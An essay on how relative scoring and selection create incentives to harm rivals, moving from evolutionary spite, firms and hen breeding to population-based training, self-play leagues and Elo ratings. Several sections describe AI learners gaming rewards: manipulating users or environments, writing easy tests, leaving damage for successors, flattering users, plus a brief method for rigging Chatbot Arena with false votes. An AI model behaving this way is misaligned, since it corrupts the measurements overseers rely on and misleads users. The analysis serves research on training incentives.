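Ireland (2006) explains in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* that the population therefore settles where it would if every member deliberately maximized its own payoff minus the others' average, the simplest relative score (r − m). It is enough for members to copy whoever is ahead, without knowing this or wishing anyone harm.

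Some games have no strategy that meets the condition. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) shows that this happens in a two-player game with finitely many strategies exactly when every strategy loses to some other, as in rock-paper-scissors. A population that copies winners can then cycle among strategies, just as a policy can cycle when the judge training it has cyclic preferences.

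A large population doesn't remove the problem if selection happens in small groups. Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, sets out a result that Christian Hilbe published in 2011. An infinite population splits at random into groups of N, and members interact and reproduce only within their group. Selection then acts as if a strategy's payoff against an opponent were proportional to

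own payoff − opponent's payoff / (N − 1)

GRPO gives this weight to an answer's effect on its groupmates. In groups of two, an opponent's loss counts as much as one's own gain, however many groups there are.

### Hamilton's spite

The biologist W. D. Hamilton had reached the same fraction in 1970 by way of genetics. Hamilton's rule holds that natural selection favours an act if

relatedness × benefit to the recipient > cost to the actor

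Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to share the actor's genes. Harm is a negative benefit, so a costly harmful act can spread only if relatedness is also negative. Relatedness is negative in a small population because the average includes the actor, which shares all of its own genes, so the other members are slightly less similar to the actor than the average is. In a population of N, the relatedness of a random other member is −1/(N − 1). A harmful act therefore spreads if the harm to the recipient is more than N − 1 times the cost to the actor, the same threshold as for the harmful move among the four learners.

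Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, accept this threshold but object to the word "spite". If the next generation has a fixed number of places, a victim's loss frees some of them, and the actor's offspring take a share. The actor may then have fewer offspring but more survivors, in which case Patel and colleagues call the act selfish. Suppose the four learners left copies in proportion to their points. The mover loses a point by making the harmful move, so the move is spiteful if one counts points. But the mover's share of the copies rises from 25% (10 of 40) to 29% (9 of 31), so the move is selfish if one counts copies.

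Under the stricter definition, spite requires an actor to single out non-relatives for harm, so that its relatives benefit from reduced competition. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) calls examples in nature extraordinarily rare, partly because researchers can seldom rule out a later benefit to the actor. A model in *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* (2024) suggests that this definition may be too strict. In the model, organisms reduce their own fitness to spoil the environment for later generations, regardless of who will suffer, and this behaviour can evolve even in local populations of 50.

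### Rivals in one market, comparators in many

In the cases so far, a mutant could harm all the members it had to beat. In Ireland's model, it can harm only some of them. N firms sell the same product in separate markets of n firms each. Every firm chooses how much to produce, and extra output lowers the price for everyone in that market. Firms copy any strategy that earns more than the average of all the others, including those in other markets. A mutant can hurt the n − 1 other firms in its own market but not the N − n firms in other markets.

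Let p be the price, c the cost of making one unit, q each firm's output and δ the fall in price caused by one more unit. A firm that makes one more unit earns p − c on it and loses δq on the units it already sells. Each of its n − 1 rivals also loses δq, which lowers the average of all N − 1 comparators by δq(n − 1)/(N − 1). The firm's lead over that average stops growing when

p − c − δq + δq(n − 1)/(N − 1) = 0

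The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. It follows that δ = p/(εnq), and substituting this gives

(p − c)/p = (N − n)/(εn(N − 1))

The left side is the mark-up, the share of the price that exceeds the cost. The table applies the formula to markets of four firms with an elasticity of 1. Buyers in each market therefore spend the same total at any price, here 1,200. Each unit costs 3 to make.

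| Firms in the comparison | Mark-up | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (one market) | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 3.50 | 43 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 3.67 | 55 |
| 40 | 0.23 | 3.90 | 69 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 4.00 | 75 |

The last row is the Cournot equilibrium, in which each firm earns as much as it can given what the others produce. Every firm sells 75 units at a price of 4. If one firm raises its output to 90, the price falls to 3.81. Its profit drops from 75 to 72.9, while each of its three rivals' profits drops to 60.7. If these four firms are the whole population, the firm that raised its output now earns the most, and the others copy it. Its profit is still above the population average when there are 20 firms in five markets, but not when there are 24 in six.

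In larger populations, smaller increases in output are advantageous, because a firm close to its most profitable output loses very little by producing slightly more. The mark-up therefore approaches 0.25 but never reaches it. With a single market, the process ends at zero profit, and no firm can start a return to higher profits because its rivals would gain more than it did. A firm that cut its output from 100 to 75 would raise its own profit from 0 to 15, but its rivals would earn 20 each.

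Comparing firms with those in other markets therefore weakens the incentive to harm rivals but doesn't remove it. A contest organiser can use the same separation. Here the firms' rivalry benefits buyers, who pay less, so whether the harm matters depends on who else the behaviour affects.

Ireland also asks whether firms would copy a rival that is going bankrupt. Suppose there are two markets of two firms, each earning 2, and one firm makes a move that leaves it with −1 and its rival with −10. The move counts as a success because the other three firms now average −2, although both firms in that market are losing money. If firms copy only strategies that at least break even, the move can't spread. This floor limits the harm but doesn't prevent it. With a fixed cost of 60 per firm, a population of twelve would end up losing about 5 each. With the floor, the price stops falling at 3.75, where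 every firm breaks even, but at the Cournot price each would make 15.

The theory applies to choosing agents as well as outputs. In a 1984 model by the economist John Vickers, owners hire managers who care about both the firm's size and its profit, and these managers already produce more than the Cournot amount. Ireland finds that a firm with a still more aggressive manager can always invade, unless the rivals in its own market are a negligible part of the comparison.

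### Muir's hens

Caged hens peck one another, sometimes to death, and farms usually trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began breeding hens that could live together with intact beaks, and he reported the results in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996). Each cage held the daughters of one father, and Muir selected or rejected each cage as a whole. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mostly because hens survived an average of 348 days instead of 169. Their daily laying rate improved less, from 52% to 68%.

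Popular versions of the experiment add a second line of hens. The biologist David Sloan Wilson, introducing an interview with Muir in Prosocial World, *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), writes that Muir also bred from the most productive hen in each cage, and that this produced birds so aggressive that only three of nine survived. The magazine Purdue Alumnus describes two cages of nine hens, one average and the other filled with the most prolific hens. The Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s* (1994) is closer to the actual experiment, describing families of half-sisters in separate cages and mentioning no second line.

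The violent birds in fact came from a commercial line. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) explains that the company had selected them for egg production while each hen lived alone in a cage. Muir says much the same in the interview that includes Wilson's version. In a companion paper on the hens' behaviour, Craig and Muir (1996) compared this line with the group-selected hens and with an unselected control from the same original stock, in cages of one and of twelve. In the cages of twelve, 89% of the commercial hens had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 54% of the control and 20% of the group-selected hens. The commercial hens laid the most eggs in single cages, while the group-selected hens laid the most in cages of twelve.

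The gap between 54% and 20% is better evidence for group selection than the fall from 68% to 8.8%. The unselected hens in the original experiment lived alone, so the fall cannot separate the effect of breeding from changes in conditions over the years. It does show that the selected hens eventually survived as well in groups as the unselected hens did alone, where 9.1% died. All these birds had intact beaks and lived in full light. Commercial farms trim beaks and dim the lights, so hens from the same lines would kill each other less often there.

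Breeders of the commercial line tested each hen alone, as an evolution strategy tests its candidates, so no hen could gain by harming another. Mortality in shared cages nevertheless seems to have risen from 54% to 89%, which Muir and colleagues attribute to the continued selection of individuals. With only one line of each kind, other differences between the lines could explain part of the gap. If Muir and colleagues are right, testing candidates separately removes the reward for harm but doesn't stop harmful traits from spreading as a by-product of selection for something else, and the breeder won't notice until the animals share a cage.

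In Muir's early work, the experiment closest to selecting individuals within groups used flour beetles. Muir told Prosocial World that beetles selected to survive on little food in a group evolved to grow fast, pupate first and eat the slower ones.

### Direct and social genetic effects

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, review the theory behind such results. An animal's genes have a direct effect D on its own growth or survival, and a social effect S on that of each animal in its group. In a group of n, the animal's full contribution, which breeders call its total breeding value, is

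D + (n − 1)S

A bird's weight depends on its own D and its cage-mates' S, but not on its own S. If the genes that make a bird heavy also make it take food from others, selecting heavy birds raises D and lowers S.

*Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) estimates that, in cages of 16, genes that add 1 gram to a quail's own weight reduce the weight of each of its 15 cage-mates by about 0.05 grams. The total loss is 0.73 grams, so the cage gains only 0.27 grams. Most of the possible improvement lies in these social effects, which have an estimated genetic variance of 234 when summed over the cage, compared with 25 for a quail's direct effects on its own weight.

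Breeders can correct for this without observing who pecks whom, by housing relatives together. A bird with harmful genes then tends to live with birds that carry the same genes, and they harm it in return. Its own weight begins to reflect its social effect. According to the formulas in Ellen and colleagues' review, selecting individuals by their own performance improves the population as much as selecting them on

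D + relatedness × (n − 1)S

This has the same form as own value + α × externality, with relatedness in place of α. Relatedness is 0 for strangers, so the harm they do to others has no weight in selection. It is 0.25 for half-siblings, 0.5 for full siblings and 1 for clones, whose social effects have full weight. Hamilton's −1/(N − 1) is on the same scale, just below zero.

A breeder who compares birds from many cages therefore removes nearly all the incentive for spite, because almost all the birds that each one is compared with live in other cages. But this raises α only to about zero. A quail no longer gains by sacrificing its own growth to hurt its cage-mates, but it still gains by eating their food. Comparing firms with those in other markets has the same limit, since firms at the Cournot equilibrium ignore the losses they cause one another.

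Ellen and colleagues calculated how many more days crossbred hens would live after one generation of selection, assuming equally strong selection throughout.

| What the breeder selects | Cages of strangers | Cages of half-sisters | Cages of full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest-lived individuals | −8.1 | 0.0 | +8.1 |
| Groups with the longest average survival | +10.5 | +17.5 | +24.1 |

When unrelated hens share a cage, selecting the individuals that survive longest shortens lives, because hens that live long tend to do so at the expense of others. Selecting whole groups always helps, but it works much better when the hens in each group are related. In a cage of unrelated hens, good and bad social effects largely average out, so cages differ less and the breeder has less variation to select from. In purebred hens, however, direct and social effects did not conflict, and the predicted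 gain from selecting individuals was 9.7 days even when cage-mates were unrelated.

### Two experiments with quail

Japanese quail compete hard and sometimes kill each other. In two related experiments, Muir selected them for weight at 43 days, with 16 birds to a cage. In the first, published in 2005, he housed birds with random cage-mates and compared two ways of choosing parents. As Ellen and colleagues report, selecting on direct effects alone produced no gain in weight, and more birds died. An index that added each bird's estimated effect on its 15 cage-mates raised weight and slightly reduced deaths. Muir and colleagues put the gain at 0.52 grams per hatch.

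In the later experiment, Muir and colleagues dropped the index and varied only the housing. They selected birds in both lines by the same standard method, which estimates a bird's genetic value from its own weight and the weights of its relatives. Each cage held half-siblings in one line and birds that all had different fathers in the other. Birds that died early, usually from fighting or pecking, counted as weighing nothing. The experiment ran for 18 selection cycles of three weeks, each about a fifth of a generation.

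| Cage-mates | Weight gain per cycle | Predicted gain | Mortality, cycles 10 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-siblings | 1.30 ± 0.31 g | 1.8 g | 6.6% |
| Unrelated birds | 0.13 ± 0.40 g | 0.1 g | 8.5% |

Neither gain differs significantly from its prediction, and the gain with unrelated birds doesn't differ significantly from zero. Ten times as much of the selection turned into growth when birds were housed with relatives instead of unrelated birds, and this difference was due to housing alone.

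This happens partly because relatives share genes and partly because the statistical method uses relatives' records. When those relatives share a cage, a family of bullies has a low average, which lowers the estimate for each member. Muir and colleagues calculate that the method in effect gave each cage-mate's weight 23% as much influence as the bird's own. Combined with a relatedness of 0.25, this gives an α of about 0.69, even though the method did not explicitly account for social effects.

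The index line gained less than half as much as the kin line, even though the index targeted total breeding value directly. Muir and colleagues think the most likely cause was errors in the estimated genetic variances, which selection changes over time. Kin housing doesn't require these estimates. The index line also had random cage-mates, and Ellen and colleagues note that related cage-mates improve accuracy more than a separate estimate of social effects does. In theory, the best scheme would therefore combine the index with kin housing.

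Selecting whole families increases inbreeding because fewer families contribute to the next generation, so Muir and colleagues recommend giving the group only some of the weight. They calculate that a 20% weight on cage-mates' performance achieves nearly as much as full group selection if the cage-mates are at least half-siblings, but that unrelated cage-mates require a weight of about 80% for a similar result.

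### Where the method works less well

Results under commercial conditions have been less consistent. Ellen and colleagues describe a breeding company that kept the candidates in single cages and selected them on the survival of their sisters in family cages. In each of three generations, the line bred for high survival outlived the line bred for low survival by 26 to 29 days. Compared with an unselected control, however, the high line lived 13 days longer in one generation, 12 days less in another and 19 days longer in the last. Cannibalism depends heavily on light, crowding and climate, which could account for some of this variation.

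Feeding conditions can also change whether direct and social effects conflict. In *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, Piles, David and colleagues (2017) compared rabbits raised in cages of eight, some with unlimited food and some with 75% of what the unlimited group ate. With unlimited food, the correlation between direct and social effects on growth was about zero. With restricted food it was −0.5, so the rabbits whose genes made them grow fastest tended to slow the growth of the others. Selecting the fastest growers is therefore much riskier when food is short. In mink, by contrast, animals that bite more also get bitten more, so selecting the least bitten animals reduces biting.

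Housing relatives together cannot improve the average of a trait that is itself relative. Ellen and colleagues give the example of winning fights. Every fight has one winner and one loser, so direct and social effects cancel exactly, and no breeding scheme can raise the average. Likewise, no training can raise the average win rate within a group.

Animals bred to get along may also do badly among animals that were not. Muir recalls in the Prosocial World interview that one pig-breeding company used group selection with great success until new owners got rid of the pigs as "a bunch of pacifists", because pigs from other lines beat them up when farmers mixed the two.

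## Population-based training in environments that learners change

Testing each hen alone removes the reward for harming rivals, but the hens can still change in ways that breeders did not select for. A similar problem can arise in population-based training, where many neural networks train side by side. Each learner usually has its own copy of the environment, so it cannot lower another's score. But selection can still favour a behaviour that each learner's own training discourages, if the behaviour changes the environment in a way that raises the learner's score later.

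### Copying the best learners

Jaderberg and colleagues designed the method to tune hyperparameters, which are training settings that a designer normally fixes in advance, such as the size of each update. In the version with truncation selection, copies of the best fifth of the learners replace the worst fifth every T training steps. The trainer then randomly changes the copies' settings, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2.

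In the original game experiments, between 10 and 80 learners trained in parallel, and the trainer scored each on its own last ten episodes. Compared with an equal number of learners with fixed random settings, the method raised performance from 93% to 106% of the human level on a set of three-dimensional tasks, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. Part of the gain came from luck, because a learner that found a good strategy by chance was soon copied throughout the population.

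These games reset after every episode, so any changes a learner makes to the environment cannot affect its scores in later episodes. Many real environments do not reset. A news recommender, for example, keeps serving users its earlier choices have influenced.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues built a very simple environment that learners change. At each step, a learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its previous one.

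| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step, whatever the learner did on the previous one. But cooperating raises the next step's reward by 1, so a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2.

The designers wanted the learner to defect. Cooperation here stands for unwanted influence, such as driving away users who are hard to predict, which reduces the learner's reward now but makes the environment easier later. To discourage such influence, they trained each learner to value only the present reward.

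A learner that cooperates with a fixed probability p earns an average of (p − 1)/2 per step. Its own updates treat the previous action as given, so they count a higher p only as a loss of reward. Selection is based on what the learners actually earned, and those with a higher p earned more.

Without selection, the learners almost always defected. With population-based training, they often cooperated, as long as the population was large and the intervals between selection steps were short. The team tested populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A large population is more likely to include an exceptionally cooperative learner, and short intervals let selection copy it more often. Results were similar in a second test, where a learner could make a poor prediction now to make a later target easier to predict.

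Cooperation appeared even with T = 1, when selection uses only a single reward. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago too, so its current reward reflects its earlier behaviour. Two control experiments support this explanation. When the team replaced selection with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward of each interval, cooperation appeared only if T was greater than 1. The team also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, without selection. A learner that usually repeats its last action mostly compares the reward of 0 for steady cooperation with the −1/2 for steady defection. From a specially chosen starting point, 10 of 30 Q-learning runs cooperated most of the time.

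### Swapping environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to another learner's environment after each step, in a fixed rotation. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to an environment before the next round. Other learners therefore receive the reward from any improvement a learner leaves behind.

With swapping, a lone cooperator in a population of defectors enters an environment where another learner has just defected, and it earns −1, the lowest reward. The learner that takes its place earns +1/2, the highest, and the rest earn −1/2. Without swapping, the cooperator would soon earn 0, the highest reward in the population.

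A small example shows how this changes the result of selection. Five learners all cooperate until learner 1 switches to defection. There are no gradient updates, and after every step a copy of the best learner replaces the worst. Krueger and colleagues work through the first steps without swapping. Learner 1 earns +1/2 by exploiting its own past cooperation, so a copy of it replaces a cooperator, say learner 2. On the next step, learner 1 faces its own past defection and earns −1/2. The table continues the example and adds a version in which each learner's environment passes to the next learner.

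| Defectors after selection at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each learner keeps its environment | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learners swap environments | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Without swapping, defectors are soon affected only by their own defections, and cooperators replace them. When learners swap environments, learner 1 keeps entering ones that a cooperator has just left, while the cooperators who enter environments that defectors have just left fall to the bottom of the ranking one after another.

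Krueger and colleagues attribute the effect to relative fitness, since a cooperator raises its successor's score and so lowers its own standing. This is only part of the reason, because under swapping, cooperation reduces the learner's reward by 1/2 whatever happens to its successor. Selection that compared learners with a fixed standard would therefore also discourage it. Swapping also prevented mostly cooperative behaviour in every Q-learning run, although Q-learning does not compare learners. There it presumably worked by breaking the link between a learner's action and the state of the environment it faces next.

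In both tests, swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level without selection. The main exception was with ten learners and T = 1, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Chance may play a part, since the descendants of one learner can quickly take over a small population that copies after every step.

### The news recommender

The team then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw used the service more. Each of 20 recommenders had its own user population and learned to predict clicks. Every ten steps, selection replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate.

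Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests shift faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster, typically until a single type remained. Some of this change would have happened without selection, because every recommendation in the simulation influences users. Recommenders under selection caused less change than the others at low accuracy, and more only above 60% accuracy. This suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good before selection can favor changing users as a way to raise its score.

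Swapping had no significant effect here on how much users changed under selection, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable for this environment because the user populations drift apart, so a recommender suited to one may be wrong for another. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the same policy is best in every copy. A real recommender would probably face diverging populations too, since its users differ by region and change over time.

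### Damage left for a successor

Context swapping is meant to make a learner indifferent to its long-run effects. But the argument from relative fitness implies that if improving an environment for a successor lowers a learner's standing, damaging it should raise that standing. The experiments did not test this inference.

Suppose a learner can lower the next reward in its environment by 1 without reducing its current reward. If it stays in that environment, it receives the lower reward itself, and selection removes the behavior. If learners swap environments, its successor receives the lower reward instead. Among ten otherwise equal learners, two of whom are replaced, each normally has a 20% chance of being replaced. If the damage is certain to put the successor in the bottom two, the chance for the learner that caused it falls to one in nine, or 11%. Among 100 learners, 20 of whom are replaced,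 it falls only to 19%. A large population therefore gives some protection against this incentive, as it does in the other cases where a candidate harms one rival.

Lasting damage would be worse because it would harm every learner that later passed through the environment, while the saboteur moved on to environments it had not yet visited. With ten learners and an interval of eight steps, seven of the saboteur's nine rivals would be in damaged environments when the trainer took the scores. Swapping works because there are more learners than steps, but this also ensures that the saboteur does not encounter its own damage before selection.

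The learners' own updates count only the present reward, so they would neither encourage nor discourage damage that leaves that reward unchanged. The habit of causing such damage would have to arise by chance before selection could spread it. A trainer could prevent that spread by scoring each learner in an environment that no other learner has used, but this is hard when the environment consists of real users.

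### Selection among language-model training runs

Population-based training is still rare for language models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied it to puzzles, mathematics, programming and simulated office tasks. Eight learners trained on separate machines, and the trainer compared their scores on held-out tasks after equal amounts of computing time. Because these scores are noisy, the trainer replaced a learner only if it was in the bottom quarter and trailed the best learner by more than a set margin.

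On the puzzles, population-based training averaged 77.6% test accuracy, compared with 75.4% for eight independent runs with carefully tuned settings. When both methods started from poor settings, population-based training reached 76.4% and the independent runs 40.9%. Copying without changing the settings reached 70.1%, so selection alone accounted for most of the improvement over independent runs.

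This arrangement uses relative scoring twice, first when each learner's updates subtract the mean reward of the other answers in the group, and again when selection compares the learners. Neither comparison rewards harming others, because the tasks start afresh and no learner affects another's results. Selection would still spread any trick that fooled the checker. The original puzzle collection contained so many unsolvable sliding puzzles that always answering "no solution" earned about half the marks for sliding puzzles, and Xu and colleagues replaced those puzzles before training.

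Selection can also act on the rewards themselves. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025), an outer loop proposes reward functions and scores each one by the validation results of the policies trained with it. Validation and test results rose together, which suggests that the outer loop did not simply exploit the validation set.

The 2020 result matters more for methods that rely on short-sighted training for safety. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write test cases for a programming task and then a program, and rewarded it when the program passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write easy tests, and its programs did badly on better, hidden tests. When the team trained each step only on its own reward, the model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on the hidden tests.

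Selection could undo this gain. A trainer who ran many such models and kept those with the highest measured reward would favour any that happened to write easier tests. If the trainer also let learners differ in how many future steps count, selection would tend to increase that number. *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses "incentivized episode" for the period that the gradients push a model to optimize over, and warns that it may differ from the episode a designer has in mind. Selection among runs can add pressure to optimize over a longer period than the gradients do.

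Companies already select among training runs using measures that cover more than a single answer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI made many versions of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and tested the best few on users. One version stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. A team that checked its tone found it too eager to flatter and to prolong conversations. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days.

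OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the company launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried it. It also says that training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably encouraged agreeable answers. Training and selection therefore pushed in the same direction, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they were opposed. We cannot tell from this case whether selection for returning users would have produced the flattery without that reward.

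In *PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026), the members of a population do affect one another's scores. Four teacher models set programming problems for four student models. A teacher scores higher the more often its student fails, but scores zero if the student never succeeds. Every ten steps, copies or combinations of the strongest teachers replace the weakest, and the same happens among the students. The population kept making harder problems, while a single model that set its own problems settled on ones it could reliably solve. The population's members averaged 27.0% on a test of recent contest problems, compared with 17.3% for the single model.

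A teacher that always taught the same student would gain from keeping it weak. If students often change teachers, however, a weak student benefits the next teacher, which is a rival. By the logic of context swapping, selection among teachers should slightly favour those that teach well. Castanyer and colleagues did not test this, and with only four students, a teacher may meet the same one again too soon for the effect to matter.

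## Leagues, Elo ratings and self-play

In a two-player game such as chess, one player's win is the other's loss, so players are supposed to make each other do worse. Relative scoring then rewards only what the designer wants, provided players cannot hurt each other outside the match and the rating reflects skill at the game. Most training systems for games meet the first condition fairly well, but ratings can fail to reflect skill even when nobody cheats.

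### The AlphaStar league

In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top tier of the strategy game StarCraft II, and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Strategies in StarCraft can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A system that trains only against the latest version of itself may go round such a cycle without improving, like a policy trained by a judge with cyclic preferences. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how a league of opponents prevented this.

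Twelve agents learned at the same time, four for each of the game's three races (the sides a player can choose). The trainer periodically saved a frozen copy of an agent as a permanent opponent, and after 44 days the league held almost 900 players. All the agents learned from wins and losses, and they differed mainly in which opponents they played.

- The three main agents played 35% of their matches against current main agents and 50% against all the frozen players. The other 15% were against old main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.
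- The three main exploiters played the current main agents or, while they were still losing heavily, earlier versions of them.
- The six league exploiters played the frozen players and looked for strategies that beat the whole league.

The trainer chose frozen opponents by difficulty. It usually weighted each opponent by (1 − x)^p, where x is the learner's chance of beating that opponent and a larger p concentrates matches on the hardest opponents. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, it used x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about their own level, because an agent that nearly always loses learns little. The table shows how often a learner would meet each of three opponents.

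| Learner's chance of winning | Equal choice | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

An exploiter is rewarded only for beating the main agents, but it ends up strengthening them because they more often face opponents they lose to. Suppose a main agent beats each of 899 frozen players 95% of the time but loses 90% of its matches to one exploiter. If every opponent were equally likely, it would meet the exploiter once in 900 matches on average and could ignore the weakness. If opponents are weighted by (1 − x)², where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent, it meets the exploiter in 26% of its matches, so fixing the weakness becomes the quickest way to earn more reward. Once it has done so, it meets the exploiter less often.

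The main agent also keeps its place in the league however often it loses, whereas population-based training may overwrite a low-scoring learner with a copy of a rival. The exploiters do not have to be good all-round players. After a main exploiter had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of matches, or had run out of time, the trainer saved a copy and reset the exploiter to a network that imitated human play, so that it could find a different weakness.

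Vinyals and colleagues measured the benefit of exploiters in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. Main agents that trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. The test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full league, which may have favoured agents that had trained against similar ones. But in the full league, the main agents also improved against 17 test strategies trained without exploiters.

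Exploiters must be strong enough to win, which takes a lot of training. *TStarBot-X* (2020) rebuilt the league on a smaller scale and found that one training period of the original length would take more than ten days. With a shorter period, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened as training went on.

### Frozen and live opponents

A frozen player doesn't learn from its matches, so losing repeatedly to the same trick leaves it exactly as strong as before. An agent therefore can't improve its future results by weakening an old version.

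Frozen players can still be exploited, as DeepMind's earlier work on Capture the Flag shows. In this video game, two teams try to steal each other's flag. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) asked two professional games testers to play against a fixed pair of trained agents. On a single map, the testers won consistently after six hours, by learning which routes the agents preferred and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. AlphaStar's ranking doesn't rule out a similar weakness, because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, which gave its human opponents little chance to study it.

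Thirty Capture the Flag agents learned in parallel by playing each other in two-against-two matches, with teammates and opponents of similar Elo rating. The trainer regularly compared pairs of agents by estimating the chance that two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. If an agent's estimated chance was too low, it copied the better agent's policy, training settings and internal rewards, which are the values an agent places on events such as picking up a flag. Each agent learned from these internal rewards, but selection depended only on winning. Internal rewards that taught agents to collect points without winning would therefore tend to disappear.

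A team's rating was the sum of its members' ratings, so small differences between agents counted double. An agent rated 100 points above another had an estimated 76% chance of winning, compared with 64% in a one-on-one match.

Teammates in a match were also rivals in selection, but an agent could not get ahead by sabotaging its teammate. Both would lose the match, their ratings would fall by the same number of points, and the opposing team's ratings would rise.

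Unlike frozen opponents, live ones learn from the match. An agent whose play taught its rivals bad habits would later face weaker rivals and might survive selection more often. Its own updates would not reinforce this behavior, and one agent among thirty has little influence on what another learns. The possibility is therefore remote, and a league of frozen players rules it out.

### Where Elo ratings mislead

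Like the single score from a reward model, an Elo rating can't represent a cycle. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating. Elo therefore gives each player a 50% chance of winning every match, although paper always beats rock.

The same thing happens in real games. Elo ratings gave one version of the Go program AlphaGo a 41% chance of beating another version and a 58% chance of beating a rival program, Zen. It won 70% and 40% of those games, so the ratings were wrong about the favourite in both pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a multidimensional Elo, which adds numbers that describe a player's place in such cycles. It predicted 72% and 46%.

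The earlier example of rock among many scissors players shows a further problem, which is that duplicated players distort ratings. To see by how much, suppose one player always chooses rock, one always chooses paper and two always choose scissors, and every pair meets equally often. Over three matches, one against each opponent, rock wins 2, each scissors player 1.5 (counting a draw as half) and paper 1. Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If scissors is rated 0, rock R and paper −R, then for rock

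1/(1 + 10^(−2R/400)) + 2/(1 + 10^(−R/400)) = 2

The first term is the predicted result against paper, and the second is the predicted result against the two scissors players. The solution is R = 92. Adding more scissors players increases the error.

| Scissors players | Rock's rating | Paper's rating | Predicted chance that rock beats paper | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
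| 2 | +92 | −92 | 74% | 0% |
| 10 | +384 | −384 | 99% | 0% |

In rock-paper-scissors, adding copies of paper or scissors to the population can change rock's Elo rating, even though rock has not changed and no player has harmed another. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that this can cause trouble when Elo guides population-based training, as it did for the Capture the Flag agents. Selection creates such copies. If it copies rock because scissors is common, the new rocks raise paper's rating, and selection then copies paper.

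Their remedy, Nash averaging, weights opponents according to a mix of players that no other mix can beat on average. If there are several such mixes, it uses the most even one. Each player's rating is its average result against that mix, in log-odds. In rock-paper-scissors, the mix is one third of each. If there are two scissors players, they share their third, and every rating stays at zero. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar example with a second rock. Switching to paper would gain nothing, because its losses to scissors would cancel its wins against both rocks.

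Clone-proof ratings have their own drawbacks. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the results can abruptly change which players count. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that the method may use only a few of the available tasks when comparing agents across tasks. It also notes that multidimensional Elo can still be manipulated by adding copies.

Nash averaging was also designed for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, introduced the first clone-proof rating for games with any number of players, whose interests may partly coincide. They tried it on language model evaluation, where both prompts and models can be treated as strategies.

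### Votes on other models' matches

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by user votes. A user sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site fits ratings to all the votes at once, so a vote can change the rating of a model that wasn't in the match. If model T has won half its matches against model X, the fit gives them similar ratings. False votes for X against other models therefore raise T's rating along with X's. A manipulator promoting T can also vote against the model ranked just above it whenever that model appears.

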